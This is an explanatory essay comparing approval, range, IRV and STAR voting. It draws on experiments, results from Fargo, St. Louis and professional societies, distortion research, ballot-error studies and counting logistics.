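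After this correction, voters approved an average of 2.58 of the ten candidates, and Hollande led with 49% approval. The top two were the same as in the official first round. The far-right Marine Le Pen fell from third to fifth, behind two candidates with fewer official votes, including the left-wing Jean-Luc Mélenchon. The only other change was that the minor candidates Philippe Poutou and Nicolas Dupont-Aignan swapped places.

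Baujard and colleagues distinguish "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings for or against, from "inclusive" ones, whom many voters like but don't necessarily prefer. Approval and range voting helped inclusive candidates, partly because voters could support more than one person. The official system helped exclusive candidates, partly because of strategic voting in the first round. According to *Vote par approbation, vote par note*, a French-language paper on the same experiment, range voting tended to widen the gap with the plurality result still further.

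The French results suggest that approval voting helps a minor candidate whom other parties' voters find acceptable, and does much less for one with a devoted but narrow following. The experiment couldn't show how parties would adapt. For example, candidates who needed approval from outside their own camp might campaign less divisively.

In a later study, *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard and other researchers interpret the approval results as a sign that the barriers between political camps were eroding in voters' minds, including those between traditional and populist parties. Official results can't show this overlap in support because they record only one choice per voter.

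### The 2016 American survey

In a survey just before the 2016 US presidential election, more than 2,000 people each voted under plurality, approval, IRV with up to three rankings, and range voting on a scale of 0 to 5. The researchers, who described their results in ProMarket, came from two French institutions and the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. These are the results for the four candidates on the shorter of the survey's two lists.

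| Candidate | Plurality, % | Approval, % | Range, average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 47.7 | 50.1 | 2.33 |
| Donald Trump | 40.5 | 42.0 | 1.89 |
| Gary Johnson (Libertarian) | 8.3 | 20.7 | 1.59 |
| Jill Stein (Green) | 3.5 | 11.5 | 1.30 |

Johnson and Stein did better under approval voting than under plurality or IRV, and better still under range voting. Stein had 3.5% of the votes, 9% of all approvals and 18% of all range points. This fits the nursery effect, though Stein's share under range voting was only about twice her share under approval voting, compared with a tenfold gap for Badnarik in 2004.

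High scores don't necessarily mean that voters want a candidate to win. On a list of nine names, the Constitution Party's Darrell Castle got 0.2% of plurality votes, approval from 2%, and an average score of 0.95, or 19% of the maximum. Many of those points probably came from people who knew little about Castle and had nothing against him. But range scores depended less than approval on who else was listed. With nine names instead of four, Johnson's approval fell from 21% to 12%, while his average score fell only from 1.59 to 1.50.

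Publicity for the survey made the gain from approval voting look larger by using the candidates' shares in the actual election as the baseline. IVN (2016), a news site for independent voters, reported that approval voting raised Johnson from 3% to 21% and Stein from 1% to 12%. Compared with the survey's own plurality question, approval voting multiplied Johnson's support by 2.5 and Stein's by 3.3.

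IVN also cites a Gallup poll from earlier that year in which only about a third of American adults knew who Johnson and Stein were. If the same share knew Johnson in November, and only they approved of him, his approval among them was about 60%, compared with Clinton's 50% among all respondents. Counting only the voters who knew each candidate could therefore have put Johnson first. But the people who knew Johnson may have been unusually sympathetic to him, so this doesn't show that he would have been as popular if everyone had known him.

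## How many candidates voters approve in real elections

In 2012, French volunteers marked an average of 2.58 out of ten candidates on ballots that did not count. Voters in binding elections have usually marked fewer. They marked 1.3 on average in the 38 approval races covered by approval.vote, a website that Felix Sargent runs. If everyone marked only one candidate, approval voting would give the same results as plurality voting.

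### How many extra marks it takes

A few extra approvals can change the winner. In the 100-voter election, Centre overtakes Left, the plurality winner, once 16 of the 75 Left and Right supporters also approve Centre. You can't tell from the average number of approvals alone whether the winner has changed, because the result also depends on which voters approve extra candidates.

| Who marks a second name | Marks per ballot | Left | Centre | Right | Winner |
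|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 40 | 25 | 35 | Left |
| 16 Left or Right supporters | 1.16 | 40 | 41 | 35 | Centre |
| 15 Left or Right supporters, and the 8 Centre supporters who prefer Left | 1.23 | 48 | 40 | 35 | Left |
| All 25 Centre supporters | 1.25 | 48 | 25 | 52 | Right |

An average also doesn't show how the marks are spread. If voters mark 1.4 names on average, 40% of them may have marked two, or 20% may have marked three. Two-seat elections need separate treatment because voters usually have two votes even under plurality.

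### Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in November 2018 with 63.5% of the vote and became the first US city to use it. St. Louis, Missouri, adopted it two years later with 68%. St. Louis uses it in a nonpartisan primary, and the two candidates with the most approvals advance to a general election.

| Election | Candidates | Places | Marks per ballot | Approval of the top candidates |
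|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, June 2020 | 7 | 2 seats | 1.8 | 44%, 42% |
| Fargo mayor, June 2022 | 7 | 1 seat | 1.4 to 1.6 | 56% to 65% |
| Fargo commission, June 2022 | 15 | 2 seats | 2.9 to 3.1 | 40% to 43%, 36% to 39% |
| Fargo commission, June 2024 | 7 | 2 seats | 2.2 | 46%, 45% |
| St. Louis mayor, March 2021 | 4 | 2 finalists | 1.6 | 57%, 46% |
| St. Louis mayor, March 2025 | 4 | 2 finalists | 1.4 | 68%, 33% |
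| St. Louis comptroller, March 2025 | 3 | 2 finalists | 1.2 | 50%, 48% |

Fargo's numbers are less certain than those from St. Louis because the city never published approval shares correctly. Early reports put both 2020 winners' approval above 50%. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) traced the mistake to a preliminary count of 18,805 ballots, which a journal article and several news and reference sites then relied on. The institute, which promotes its own multiple-vote system, used precinct records to find the true count, 23,819. The Center for Election Science has since corrected its account, Raleigh's *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* (2020).

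The 2022 averages remain unsettled because the number of ballots is uncertain. The higher averages in the table use an estimate of 15,090 ballots. *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin 2022, revised by the center in 2024) gives 1.37 marks per ballot for mayor and 2.90 for the commission, which imply about 17,500 ballots in the mayoral race and 16,000 in the commission race. Mayor Tim Mahoney won with a majority under all of these ballot counts.

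The two winners of Fargo's 2016 commission election had 16% and 15% of all votes cast, but each voter had two votes. In 2018, still under plurality, Fargo voters cast 1.6 votes on average. At that rate, 16% of the votes is about 26% of the ballots. The rise to 44% in 2020 was therefore much smaller than it looks in the comparison supporters often make with 2016, and part of it may reflect a smaller field, since 11 candidates stood in 2016. Approval voting added only about 0.2 marks per ballot between 2018 and 2020.

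In St. Louis's 2025 mayoral primary, 67.2% of the 34,945 voters approved one candidate, 26.1% approved two, 6.3% approved three and 0.4% approved all four, according to the record of every ballot used in approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025). Cara Spencer and Tishaura Jones reached the general election, which Spencer won with 64%, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri, 2025*. Jones had beaten Spencer in the 2021 general election with 52%.

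The extra marks probably did not change the finalists. Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election* lists how many voters chose each combination of names. If each voter had instead cast one vote, for somebody they marked, Spencer would still have come first, because 14,588 people marked only Spencer and no rival had more than 11,612 marks in total. Jones was the only name marked on 6,730 ballots. Even if everyone who marked Jones and somebody else had voted for somebody else, the third-placed Michael Butler would have needed the votes of at least 73% of the people who marked Butler and somebody else to overtake Jones.

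In two three-candidate races in St. Louis in 2025, voters approved an average of 1.23 candidates for comptroller (approval.vote, *St. Louis, MO Comptroller*, 2025) and 1.27 for Ward 3 alderman (approval.vote, *St. Louis, MO Alderman*, 2025). Begich would have needed an average of 1.25 in Alaska, which is between the two.

In December 2025, the Utah Forward Party held an online approval vote to replace state senator Daniel Thatcher. Every registered voter in the district could take part. Emily Buss won with 47.2% approval, and the 1,324 voters approved an average of 1.7 candidates each.

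### Scientific societies and alumni

Professional societies have used approval voting for longer than any American city. Brams and Fishburn, who helped persuade several societies to adopt it, call its record mixed. By 2003, societies with several hundred thousand members in total were using it, but no government used it in public elections. Brams and Fishburn blame this on a lack of support from insiders such as politicians and parties.

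Evidence that approval voting can change a winner comes from a 1985 experiment by The Institute of Management Sciences. Members received an unofficial approval ballot along with the official plurality one, and 85% of those who voted returned both. Under plurality, candidate C beat B by 835 votes to 827, with 166 for A. Scaled up to all voters, the approval ballots gave B 1,224 approvals, C 1,054 and A 486. A's supporters approved B more often than C, and more of C's supporters approved B than B's supporters approved C. Members also ranked the candidates, and on the best estimate B and C would have tied head-to-head at 914 votes each. The institute adopted approval voting in 1987.

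In the Mathematical Association of America's 1987 election, 79% of 3,924 voters approved only one of the five candidates. The winner received 1,267 approvals and led by 28% among voters who approved only one candidate, so the ballots approving more than one made no visible difference to the result.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had a more political reason to adopt approval voting. In 1986, Irwin Feerst, a critic of its leadership, came within 242 votes of beating both of the board's candidates for president-elect, who had split the majority. The board made the change in November 1987, and Feerst called it a move against his candidacy. In 1988, he finished last of four. According to the published counts, 61% of the members who approved anyone approved only one candidate, and the average was 1.5 candidates, while 5,605 members approved every candidate except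 Feerst. He would almost certainly have lost under plurality too, since his 11,221 approvals barely exceeded the 10,738 ballots that approved only the winner.

The IEEE dropped approval voting in 2002. Its executive director told Brams that few members were using it and that it was no longer needed. FairVote's *Voting method debates go way back* quotes a 2004 letter in the institute's newspaper, according to which 80% of members did not use it, a figure the range voting campaign also cites. The figure means little without the number of candidates, because in a two-candidate race a voter can affect the result only by approving exactly one. Brams warned the IEEE that split votes could return now that candidates could get on the ballot fairly easily.

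As of 2003, the IEEE was the only society Brams and Fishburn knew of that had adopted approval voting and then dropped it. In 2009, Dartmouth College's alumni voted 82% to 18% to drop it for elections to the college's board of trustees. Supporters of the change, quoted in FairVote's *Dartmouth alumni oust approval voting 82% to 18%*, argued that when alumni don't mark several names, the three official candidates split the majority and a petition candidate benefits. The IEEE had adopted approval voting to prevent the same problem.

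### Why voters mark one name

A voter who approves only one candidate may be withholding other approvals for strategic reasons or may find no one else acceptable. Even Nagel, who warned of a return to plurality voting, granted before St. Louis adopted the system that some voters may find only one candidate acceptable, according to Penn Today's *Proposition D seeks to remake St. Louis elections*.

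Some Fargo voters marked only one name for strategic reasons. Steven Hill, an IRV advocate, cited a poll in which about 60% of voters in the 2022 mayoral race marked one name, and another study in which 24% said they did so because a second mark might hurt their favourite. Mahoney said, "I would probably bet that every candidate says just vote once." In a Fargo poll run by opponents of approval voting, 30% of those who had marked one name gave a strategic reason and 57% said it was their sincere opinion. The pollsters had an interest in finding strategic voting, which makes the larger share for sincerity more credible.

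Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*, replied to Hill that marking one name is often good strategy for supporters of the two frontrunners and bad strategy for other voters. Smith estimated that well-advised Fargo voters would mark 1.4 to 1.9 names on average, and took the reported 1.59 as proof that they had voted intelligently. The revised average of 1.37 falls just below that range. An average can't show whether they voted intelligently, since honest voters with one acceptable candidate and one or two long shots could produce the same number.

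In St. Louis in 2025, 61% of voters who marked Spencer and 58% of those who marked Tishaura Jones marked nobody else, compared with 16% for Butler and 17% for Andrew Jones, who came last. Strategic voting would produce roughly this pattern, because a supporter of a long shot has more reason to add a frontrunner. Part of the gap is arithmetic, though, because someone who marks three names counts as a supporter of all three candidates.

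The contest for second place points the other way. Spencer was far ahead, and Jones beat Butler by 2,911 marks for the other place in the general election. If 2,912 of the 14,588 people who marked only Spencer had also marked Butler, Jones, the sitting mayor, would have been eliminated. Tactical Spencer supporters who wanted a new mayor had good reason to do this, unless they thought Butler would be harder to beat or didn't realize how safe Spencer was. Most people who marked only Spencer seem to have simply voted for the candidate they wanted.

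Habit may also play a part. *We Oppose Approval Voting*, an open letter against a proposal for Seattle, cites the political scientist David Kimball, who found that voters in majority-White wards of St. Louis were more likely to mark several names than voters in majority-Black wards. The letter treats this as a matter of fairness. The gap could equally come from how many acceptable candidates each group saw on the ballot, and ward totals can't distinguish that from habit.

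Ballots alone don't show whether voters leave candidates off for strategic reasons or because they dislike them. Researchers would need to ask the same voters to rate every candidate and say whom they expected to win, and then compare the answers with their ballots. Strategic voters would leave off candidates they rated highly, mostly those in a close race with their favourite, while honest voters would leave off only candidates they rated poorly. The 1985 experiment offers a rough starting point, because its approval ballots did not affect the result and so gave members no strategic reason to hold back. Members approved 1.5 of the three candidates on average, compared with about 1.25 candidates in the two St. Louis races. But engineers and managers choosing a colleague may like more of the candidates than city voters do.

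### Repeals, bans and the record of IRV

North Dakota's legislature ended approval voting in Fargo. In 2023, it passed a ban sponsored by Representative Ben Koppelman, a Republican from neighbouring West Fargo. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed the bill, calling it state overreach, and the Senate upheld the veto. Koppelman tried again in 2025 with a bill that also covered IRV, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it that April.

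According to Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025), Koppelman said approval voting favors "vanilla" candidates who avoid hard stances. The societies' ballots give this claim little support. In 12 of the 16 multi-candidate contests that Brams and Fishburn examined, the winner led both among voters who marked few names and among those who marked many. In the other four, the winner did better among those who marked few. However, Koppelman was talking about politicians, and society elections are rarely partisan. Secretary of State Michael Howe wanted one voting method for the whole state, but he told legislators that Fargo's elections had caused no problems, according to Kiowa County Press' *North Dakota moves closer banning alternative voting methods*. In 1987, the state Senate passed a bill to introduce approval voting in some statewide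 elections, but the bill failed in the House.

Fargo elected its next mayor by plurality on 9 June 2026 from five candidates, broadly two conservatives, two liberals and a moderate. In MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Eggers said that with so many candidates, someone with little support could win. The commission's minutes for 6 July list Josh Boschee, one of the five, among its voting members, which indicates that Boschee won.

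As of March 2026, St. Louis was the only US city using approval voting, according to Ballotpedia's *Approval Voting*. The Center for Election Science reports that 69% of the city's voters backed a measure to keep the system, against the wishes of the aldermen.

Many more places have adopted IRV than approval voting, but IRV has also lost more often. Maine, New York City and Alaska adopted it between 2016 and 2020, while Massachusetts rejected it. Smith points out that IRV averaged 55% in those four referendums, while approval voting won its two with an average of 66%. Three of the four IRV votes were statewide, though, and IRV won 74% in New York City, the only city. Seattle voters chose IRV when offered both systems in 2022.

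Voters in six states rejected every statewide election reform on the 2024 general election ballot (Bailey 2026, *Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?*). Several of those measures included IRV. The District of Columbia adopted IRV that year, and Alaska kept it by 743 votes. Alaskans voted on repeal again in November 2026 and kept IRV (Lopez 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*).

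No government appears to elect its officials by plain range voting, so nobody knows how many voters would support only one candidate on a binding range ballot. *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* puts the figure at about 19%, compared with 80% at the IEEE. It argues that range voting would therefore avoid the IEEE's reason for returning to plurality, but the 19% comes from the campaign's own polling.

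## Expressive ballots against simple ballots

Range voting campaigners expect fewer people to support only one candidate on a range ballot than on an approval ballot, because a range ballot lets them express their opinions in more detail. The value of that detail depends on whether it leads to better winners and how much trouble it causes.

### What each ballot can record

You can measure how expressive a ballot is by counting the ways to fill it in. The table gives this count for five candidates and converts it to bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

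| Ballot | Ways to fill it in | Bits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | 2.3 | Everything except the favourite |
| Approval | 32 | 5 | The order of two approved candidates |
| Strict ranking | 120 | 6.9 | Strength of preference, and ties |
| Scores 0 to 5 | 7,776 | 12.9 | Small differences |
| Scores 0 to 99 | 10 billion | 33.2 | Almost nothing |

American IRV ballots usually let voters stop early, which raises the number of rankings from 120 to 325.

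A ranking usually takes more bits than an approval ballot, but each records something the other misses. A voter with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C gives the same ranking as one with 10, 1 and 0. If both approve every candidate above their own average utility, the first marks A and B and the second marks only A. But an approval ballot that marks A and B doesn't show which of the two the voter prefers, while a ranking does.

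A 0 to 5 ballot lets voters both rank candidates and show how strongly they prefer them, within limits. A voter who uses all six scores to rank six candidates cannot also show how strongly they prefer one to another, and a seventh candidate has to share a score.

### What missing information can cost

Computer scientists use a number called distortion to measure how much worse an election's outcome can be because ballots leave out information about voters' utilities. Many sets of utilities could produce the same ballots. Distortion is the largest possible ratio, across all those sets, of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that no voter counts for more than another.

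Suppose we know how the 100 voters rank Left, Centre and Right, but not their utilities. The middle column shows the distortion for each possible winner. The last column shows the distortion if each voter also tells us whether their second choice is worth at least half as much to them as their first.

| Winner | Rankings alone | Rankings and one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right | 4.9 | 4.9 |
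| Centre | 5.8 | 1.2 |

With rankings alone, Centre looks like the riskiest choice. The 75 Left and Right supporters all rank Centre second, but they might care only about their favourites, while Centre's own 25 supporters might like all three candidates equally. Centre's total would then be 8.3 and Left's 48.3. A rule that minimized distortion would therefore elect Left, although Centre has by far the highest total under the voters' actual utilities. The extra question rules out that possibility because the 75 answer yes, since 6 is more than half of 10, and Centre becomes the safest choice.

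The current result for ranked ballots, given in *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), is that distortion must grow in proportion to m² for m candidates unless the rule picks winners partly by chance. Plurality achieves this rate, and Shah gives a short proof in lecture slides. The plurality winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each is worth at least 1/m, so with n voters the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total can be more than n, so distortion is at most m².

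Fuller rankings don't help. Suppose 100 voters split their first places equally among A, B, C and D, and all rank E second. If the rule elects E, the voters may not value E at all, so the distortion has no limit. If it elects A, then A may be worth only 1/5 to each of A's 25 supporters, while the other 75 voters may value E as much as their favourite. E's total value is then 42.5 and A's is 5, a distortion of 8.5.

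Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, worked out how many bits each voter must supply for a rule to reach a given distortion. With m candidates, a rule that puts one fixed question to every voter needs about m/d bits to reach a distortion of d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their main finding is that a rule that draws the common question at random needs only about m/d³. The kind of information also matters. A full ranking takes about m log m bits, but even a randomized rule can't use rankings to reduce distortion below about √m. If voters instead give approximate utilities for their top candidates, a rule can keep distortion below a fixed number, however many candidates stand, with fewer bits than a ranking takes.

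This supports range voting's main idea, that a rough measure of how strongly voters feel is worth more than a precise order. But the result assumes that voters report their utilities honestly, and it describes the worst case. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, by Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, also studies worst-case regret, which is the largest possible gap per voter between the best candidate's total utility and the winner's. When each voter's utilities sum to 1, the best guarantee for a ranked-ballot rule that doesn't use chance is a regret of 1/2.

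Typical losses are much smaller. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated elections with eight voters and ten options, using random utilities, ratings of jokes, and rankings of sushi and T-shirt designs. The average ratios in their charts stay below 1.25. Bayesian regret is also an average, so its results can look much milder than those for distortion, which measures the worst case.

### Approval voting's worst case

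Other researchers represent voters and candidates as points in a space and measure a voter's loss by the distance to the winner. This assumption greatly limits how strongly voters can feel about their choices. Distortion is then the winner's total distance from voters divided by the best candidate's. The lowest distortion a ranked rule can guarantee without using chance is 3, whatever the number of candidates. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) lists a distortion of 2m − 1 for plurality and Borda's system with m candidates, or 9 with five. IRV's distortion grows at most with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

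Approval voting has no such limit, because its result depends on where voters set their cut-offs. If everyone approves every candidate, any of them can win. But for any set of positions, some choice of cut-offs elects the best candidate.

Pierczyński and Skowron then assume that all voters approve candidates within the same distance of themselves. The distortion is 3 if between a quarter and a half of voters approve the best candidate. It rises to 9 if only 10% do, and to 6 if 80% do. Approval voting therefore does worst when voters are very strict or very generous.

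Voters can't agree on the right distance without knowing where everyone stands. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, give them a simpler rule that uses a poll of first choices. Each voter approves candidates in order of preference until the approved ones together have at least 38.2% of first choices. The distortion is then at most 4.24, and no approval rule that treats voters alike and uses only such polls can guarantee a lower distortion.

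In the 100-voter election, Left supporters mark only Left, who has 40%. Everyone else has to mark two candidates to reach the threshold. Centre wins with 60 marks, against 52 for Right and 48 for Left.

So an approval ballot and a poll together come close to the guarantee of the best ranked rules, even though an approval ballot takes fewer bits than a ranked one. The guarantee weakens only slightly if the poll is slightly wrong. But it holds only if all voters follow the rule, and a Centre supporter whose second choice is Left might not want to help Left beat Centre.

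*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) reviews another way to remove the doubt about cut-offs, in which voters mark every candidate whose value passes a stated threshold. This gives approval marks a common meaning, but voters would first have to put a value on each candidate.

### How many score levels are enough

Approval voting rounds a voter's opinion to the top or bottom of the scale, which can introduce an error of up to half the scale. The largest rounding error falls to a quarter of the scale with three levels, a tenth with six (0 to 5), a twentieth with eleven (0 to 10), and about half of one per cent with a hundred (0 to 99). Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra levels. Errors partly cancel out when voters' opinions vary, since some round up and others round down.

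STAR's designers chose a 0 to 5 scale to balance expressiveness with simplicity. Wolk and colleagues report that Quinn's early simulations found clearly better winners with this scale than with shorter ones, and diminishing returns with longer ones. They also cite psychological research in which ratings stay reliable up to about six or seven options, after which mental effort becomes the limit. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2016) reports that coarser scales for product ratings predict people's tastes less well but collect more information per second of the user's time.

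Range voting campaigners think voters can use a longer scale. *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* cites a range vote among French presidential voters whose scores formed three separate peaks, and concludes that voters sometimes need at least seven levels. But three peaks with dips between them need only five levels if the outer peaks are at the ends of the scale, and seven if both are away from the ends. The peaks may also come from a habit of choosing round numbers. Still, many of the French voters used the middle of the scale, which an approval ballot would not have let them do.

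The labels on a scale matter as well as the number of levels, as the problem of blanks on the −1 to 1 scale showed. French voters have also graded with words. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) describes a participatory budget in which residents choose public projects using four grades, roughly "I love it", "I like it", "why not" and "I'm not convinced".

### Marking the ballot

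Marking two names spoils a plurality ballot, but an approval ballot is valid with any number of marks. Approval voting therefore removes the most common marking error, which Americans call an overvote. It also introduces an error that the count can't detect, when a voter marks only one name because they haven't noticed that they can mark more.

Ranked ballots allow more kinds of mistakes. A voter can give two candidates the same ranking (an overvote), give one candidate several rankings, or skip a ranking. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley studied 3.09 million ballots from 165 ranked races in a paper published in *Political Behavior* in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked choice voting (RCV)*. Nearly one voter in 20 made at least one error, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study: 1 in 20 voters make ballot mistakes with ranked choice voting*. Officials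 rejected 0.35% of ballots in the first round of counting and 0.53% by the last.

Penn Today's *Ranked ‘avoid’* reports that votes in ranked-choice races are nearly ten times as likely to be rejected for an improper mark as votes in other races. The ratio is large mainly because so few single-choice ballots are rejected, about 0.05% or less on these figures.

In *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, a critique on the website of Volić's Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, Parry and Kidd argue that most of these errors are harmless. In Pettigrew and Radley's data, 2.4% of ballots ranked a candidate more than once, 2.0% skipped a ranking and 0.6% had an overvote. A count can easily pass over a repeated or skipped ranking, and only an overvote makes a ranking unreadable. By their calculation, about 84% of the rejected ballots contained an overvote.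 They also object that studies often compare very different contests, with more candidates and closer results in the ranked races than in the single-choice ones.

Voters may also learn to use more complex ballots. After New York City's first ranked primaries in 2021, Lindsey Cormack found more spoiled ballots in districts with lower incomes and less education. Cormack's *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) found that the rate of spoiled ballots had fallen substantially by the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, and that the link with education had weakened but not disappeared.

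Scottish voters have not improved in the same way. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) reports that about 1.9% of ballots in Scotland's ranked council elections are rejected and that this rate has not fallen over time. It suggests that voting this way only once every five years may be too infrequent for voters to learn. These elections also fill several seats at once, so they are weak evidence about IRV.

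An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different contests. Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, asked more than 6,000 people in four states to vote in a mock presidential election in 2020. They randomly gave each person a single-mark, ranked or graded ballot, and a list of six or eight candidates. Grades ran from A to F and counted as 4 to 0 points, so the graded ballot was a form of range voting.

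The odds of at least one mistake were about 2.4 times as high on ranked ballots as on single-mark ones, and 1.4 times as high on graded ballots. But neither type made voters more likely to cast a void ballot. Any mistake voids a single-mark ballot, while a voter who gives one candidate two grades can still grade the others. Graded ballots may have had slightly fewer void votes, though the evidence is weak.

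The participants were paid volunteers using a computer, with a short explanation and no poll workers or queues. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that range ballots would disenfranchise many people. It also suggests that approval ballots lead to slightly fewer marking errors.

Whether a few rejected ballots matter depends on who cast them. Utah Valley University's *Addressing increased error rates* argues they are unlikely to change the winner, because there is no good reason to think one candidate's supporters are more easily confused. Cormack's findings on education give some reason to doubt this. But if officials reject 0.5% of ballots and those voters would have split 60 to 40, the loss changes the margin by only 0.1% of the vote.

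### Deciding what to mark

Voters using IRV must compare candidates with each other, while those using approval voting judge each candidate separately, so ranking takes far more work when the list is long. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* uses an election with 78 candidates. Sorting them into a strict order can take 383 or more pairwise comparisons, while approving or rejecting each one takes 78 decisions.

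Few people would rank all 78 candidates, but a partial ranking causes a different problem. Suppose a voter knows five candidates, likes two and dislikes three. Ranking all five places the three disliked candidates above 73 unknown ones. Ranking only the two liked candidates leaves out the voter's dislike of the other three. An approval ballot also doesn't separate disliked candidates from unknown ones, but a range ballot can record liked, disliked and unknown candidates separately if the count ignores blanks.

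When there are only a few well-known candidates, ranking them is easier than deciding where to set an approval cut-off. Frank and Peters call this decision the main drawback of approval voting, since a voter has no single true approval ballot. A range voter can avoid it by giving a doubtful candidate a middle score, but a strategic range voter faces the same decision as an approval voter.

IRV voters rarely need to work out more than their true order of preference, because ranking strategically seldom helps them. IRV therefore requires the least strategic thought of the three systems, but the most comparison of candidates when there are many.

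### Understanding the ballot and the result

Voters in most surveys say they understand ranked ballots. In an exit poll at New York's 2021 primaries, 95% of voters called the ballot easy and more than three-quarters said they understood it very or extremely well, according to The Fulcrum. Two groups that support ranked voting ran the poll with Edison Research. FairVote (2026), which also campaigns for the system, reported that 78% of voters in Washington, DC, found their ballot simple after the city's first ranked primaries that June.

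Voters' own reports are an imperfect measure of how difficult a ballot is. New America's *The Voting Experience* describes research in which older voters were more likely to report difficulty but also more likely to fill in their ballots correctly.

In a master's project at Duke University, *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked-Choice Voting*, Barkley (2025) randomly gave people a single-choice ballot or one of five ranked ballot designs. People given ranked ballots rated them slightly less simple than single-choice ballots but no more confusing, and felt they captured their preferences better. They were less satisfied with the voting method but more satisfied with the outcome. Only a grid-shaped ballot with poor instructions made people less confident that officials would count their vote correctly. Good ballot design may therefore matter as much as the choice of voting system.

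Voters can find a ballot easy to fill in without understanding why somebody won. An approval voting result can be explained with one number per candidate. Range voting also gives one number per candidate, but voters may disagree about what an average of 6 means, and rules for blanks and quorums make the result harder to explain. An IRV result has to be explained round by round, and sometimes the plurality leader loses or, as in Burlington, the winner would have lost with more first-place votes.

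Worry about complexity also affects whether voters adopt a system. In exit polls from states that rejected IRV in 2024, voters called it complicated and disliked the out-of-state money behind it, according to Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024).

### Counting the ballots

Under plurality, approval and range voting, each precinct can add up its own ballots and report one total per candidate, and officials then add the precinct totals. This doesn't work for IRV, because nobody knows which second choices will matter until the whole electorate's first choices have been counted. A precinct could report a total for every remaining candidate after every possible set of eliminations, but that list quickly gets very long as the number of candidates grows.

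| System | Totals per precinct, 5 candidates | Totals per precinct, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range | 5 | 10 |
| Condorcet, two-way contests | 20 | 90 |
| STAR | 25 | 100 |
| IRV | 80 | 5,120 |

Range voting needs twice as many totals if it uses averages, because each precinct must also report how many voters scored each candidate. Election offices that use IRV usually collect the ballots or their electronic records in one place instead. This works, but it delays the result and makes it harder for precincts to check the count themselves. Kincannon, Menon and Thorning (2025) found in *Reform Meets Reality*, a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, that the cost of introducing IRV varies between jurisdictions.

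Older machines can also count range ballots. Jan Kok showed how to treat each candidate as a separate contest with the options 0 to 9, so any machine that handles several plurality contests can count the ballots.

IRV also needs rules for faulty rankings. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) reports that these rules differ between jurisdictions and affect how many ballots officials disqualify. In Alaska, two skipped rankings in a row cancel all later rankings, while other offices continue to the next ranking, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023). The first count in that Oakland race handled such ballots wrongly and produced the wrong winner.

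*Counting by the Book* (2026) compares interpretations of Alaska's rule on overvotes. Suppose a voter ranks A first, B and C both second, and D third, and the count eliminates B and C, then A. Under one interpretation, the ballot passes to D because the overvote no longer matters. Under another, the ballot no longer counts. Approval ballots don't raise this question because voters may approve any number of candidates.

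Exact ties are rarer under range voting with scores of 0 to 99 than with single marks, but the trouble in Florida in 2000 came from a close result. Smith accepts that near-ties are only somewhat rarer under range voting. If most voters give only top and bottom scores, its advantage in ties largely disappears.

A long scale also creates a privacy problem. Officials in Alaska and St. Louis publish a record of every ballot, which lets outsiders check the count. With ten billion possible range ballots, a voter could agree with a vote buyer on an unusual pattern of scores, and the buyer could then look for it in the records. Long rankings have the same weakness. Approval ballots give a voter almost no way to prove a vote to a buyer, because with five candidates there are only 32 possible ballots.

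### Does range voting dominate approval voting?

Smith argues in *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* that range voting is at least as good as approval voting whether voters are strategic or honest. Strategic voters give only top and bottom scores, so the two systems are the same for them. Honest voters give more information with range ballots, so their elections have better winners. Real electorates contain both kinds of voter, and range voting is only slightly more complex.

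A range voter can do everything an approval voter can, but this doesn't guarantee a better result for everyone, because other voters have more choices too. Suppose 55 voters prefer A to B, 45 prefer B to A, and all give C 0. Each voter gives their favourite 10 and values their second choice at either 4 or 6. Honest approval voters approve every candidate they value above their own average.

| Second choice worth | Ballots | A | B | Winner |
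|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Range, all honest | 730 | 670 | A |
| 4 | Range, B's supporters give A 0 | 550 | 670 | B |
| 4 | Approval, all honest | 55 | 45 | A |
| 6 | Range, all honest | 820 | 780 | A |
| 6 | Range, B's supporters give A 0 | 550 | 780 | B |
| 6 | Approval, all honest | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 6 | Approval, B's supporters drop A | 55 | 100 | B |

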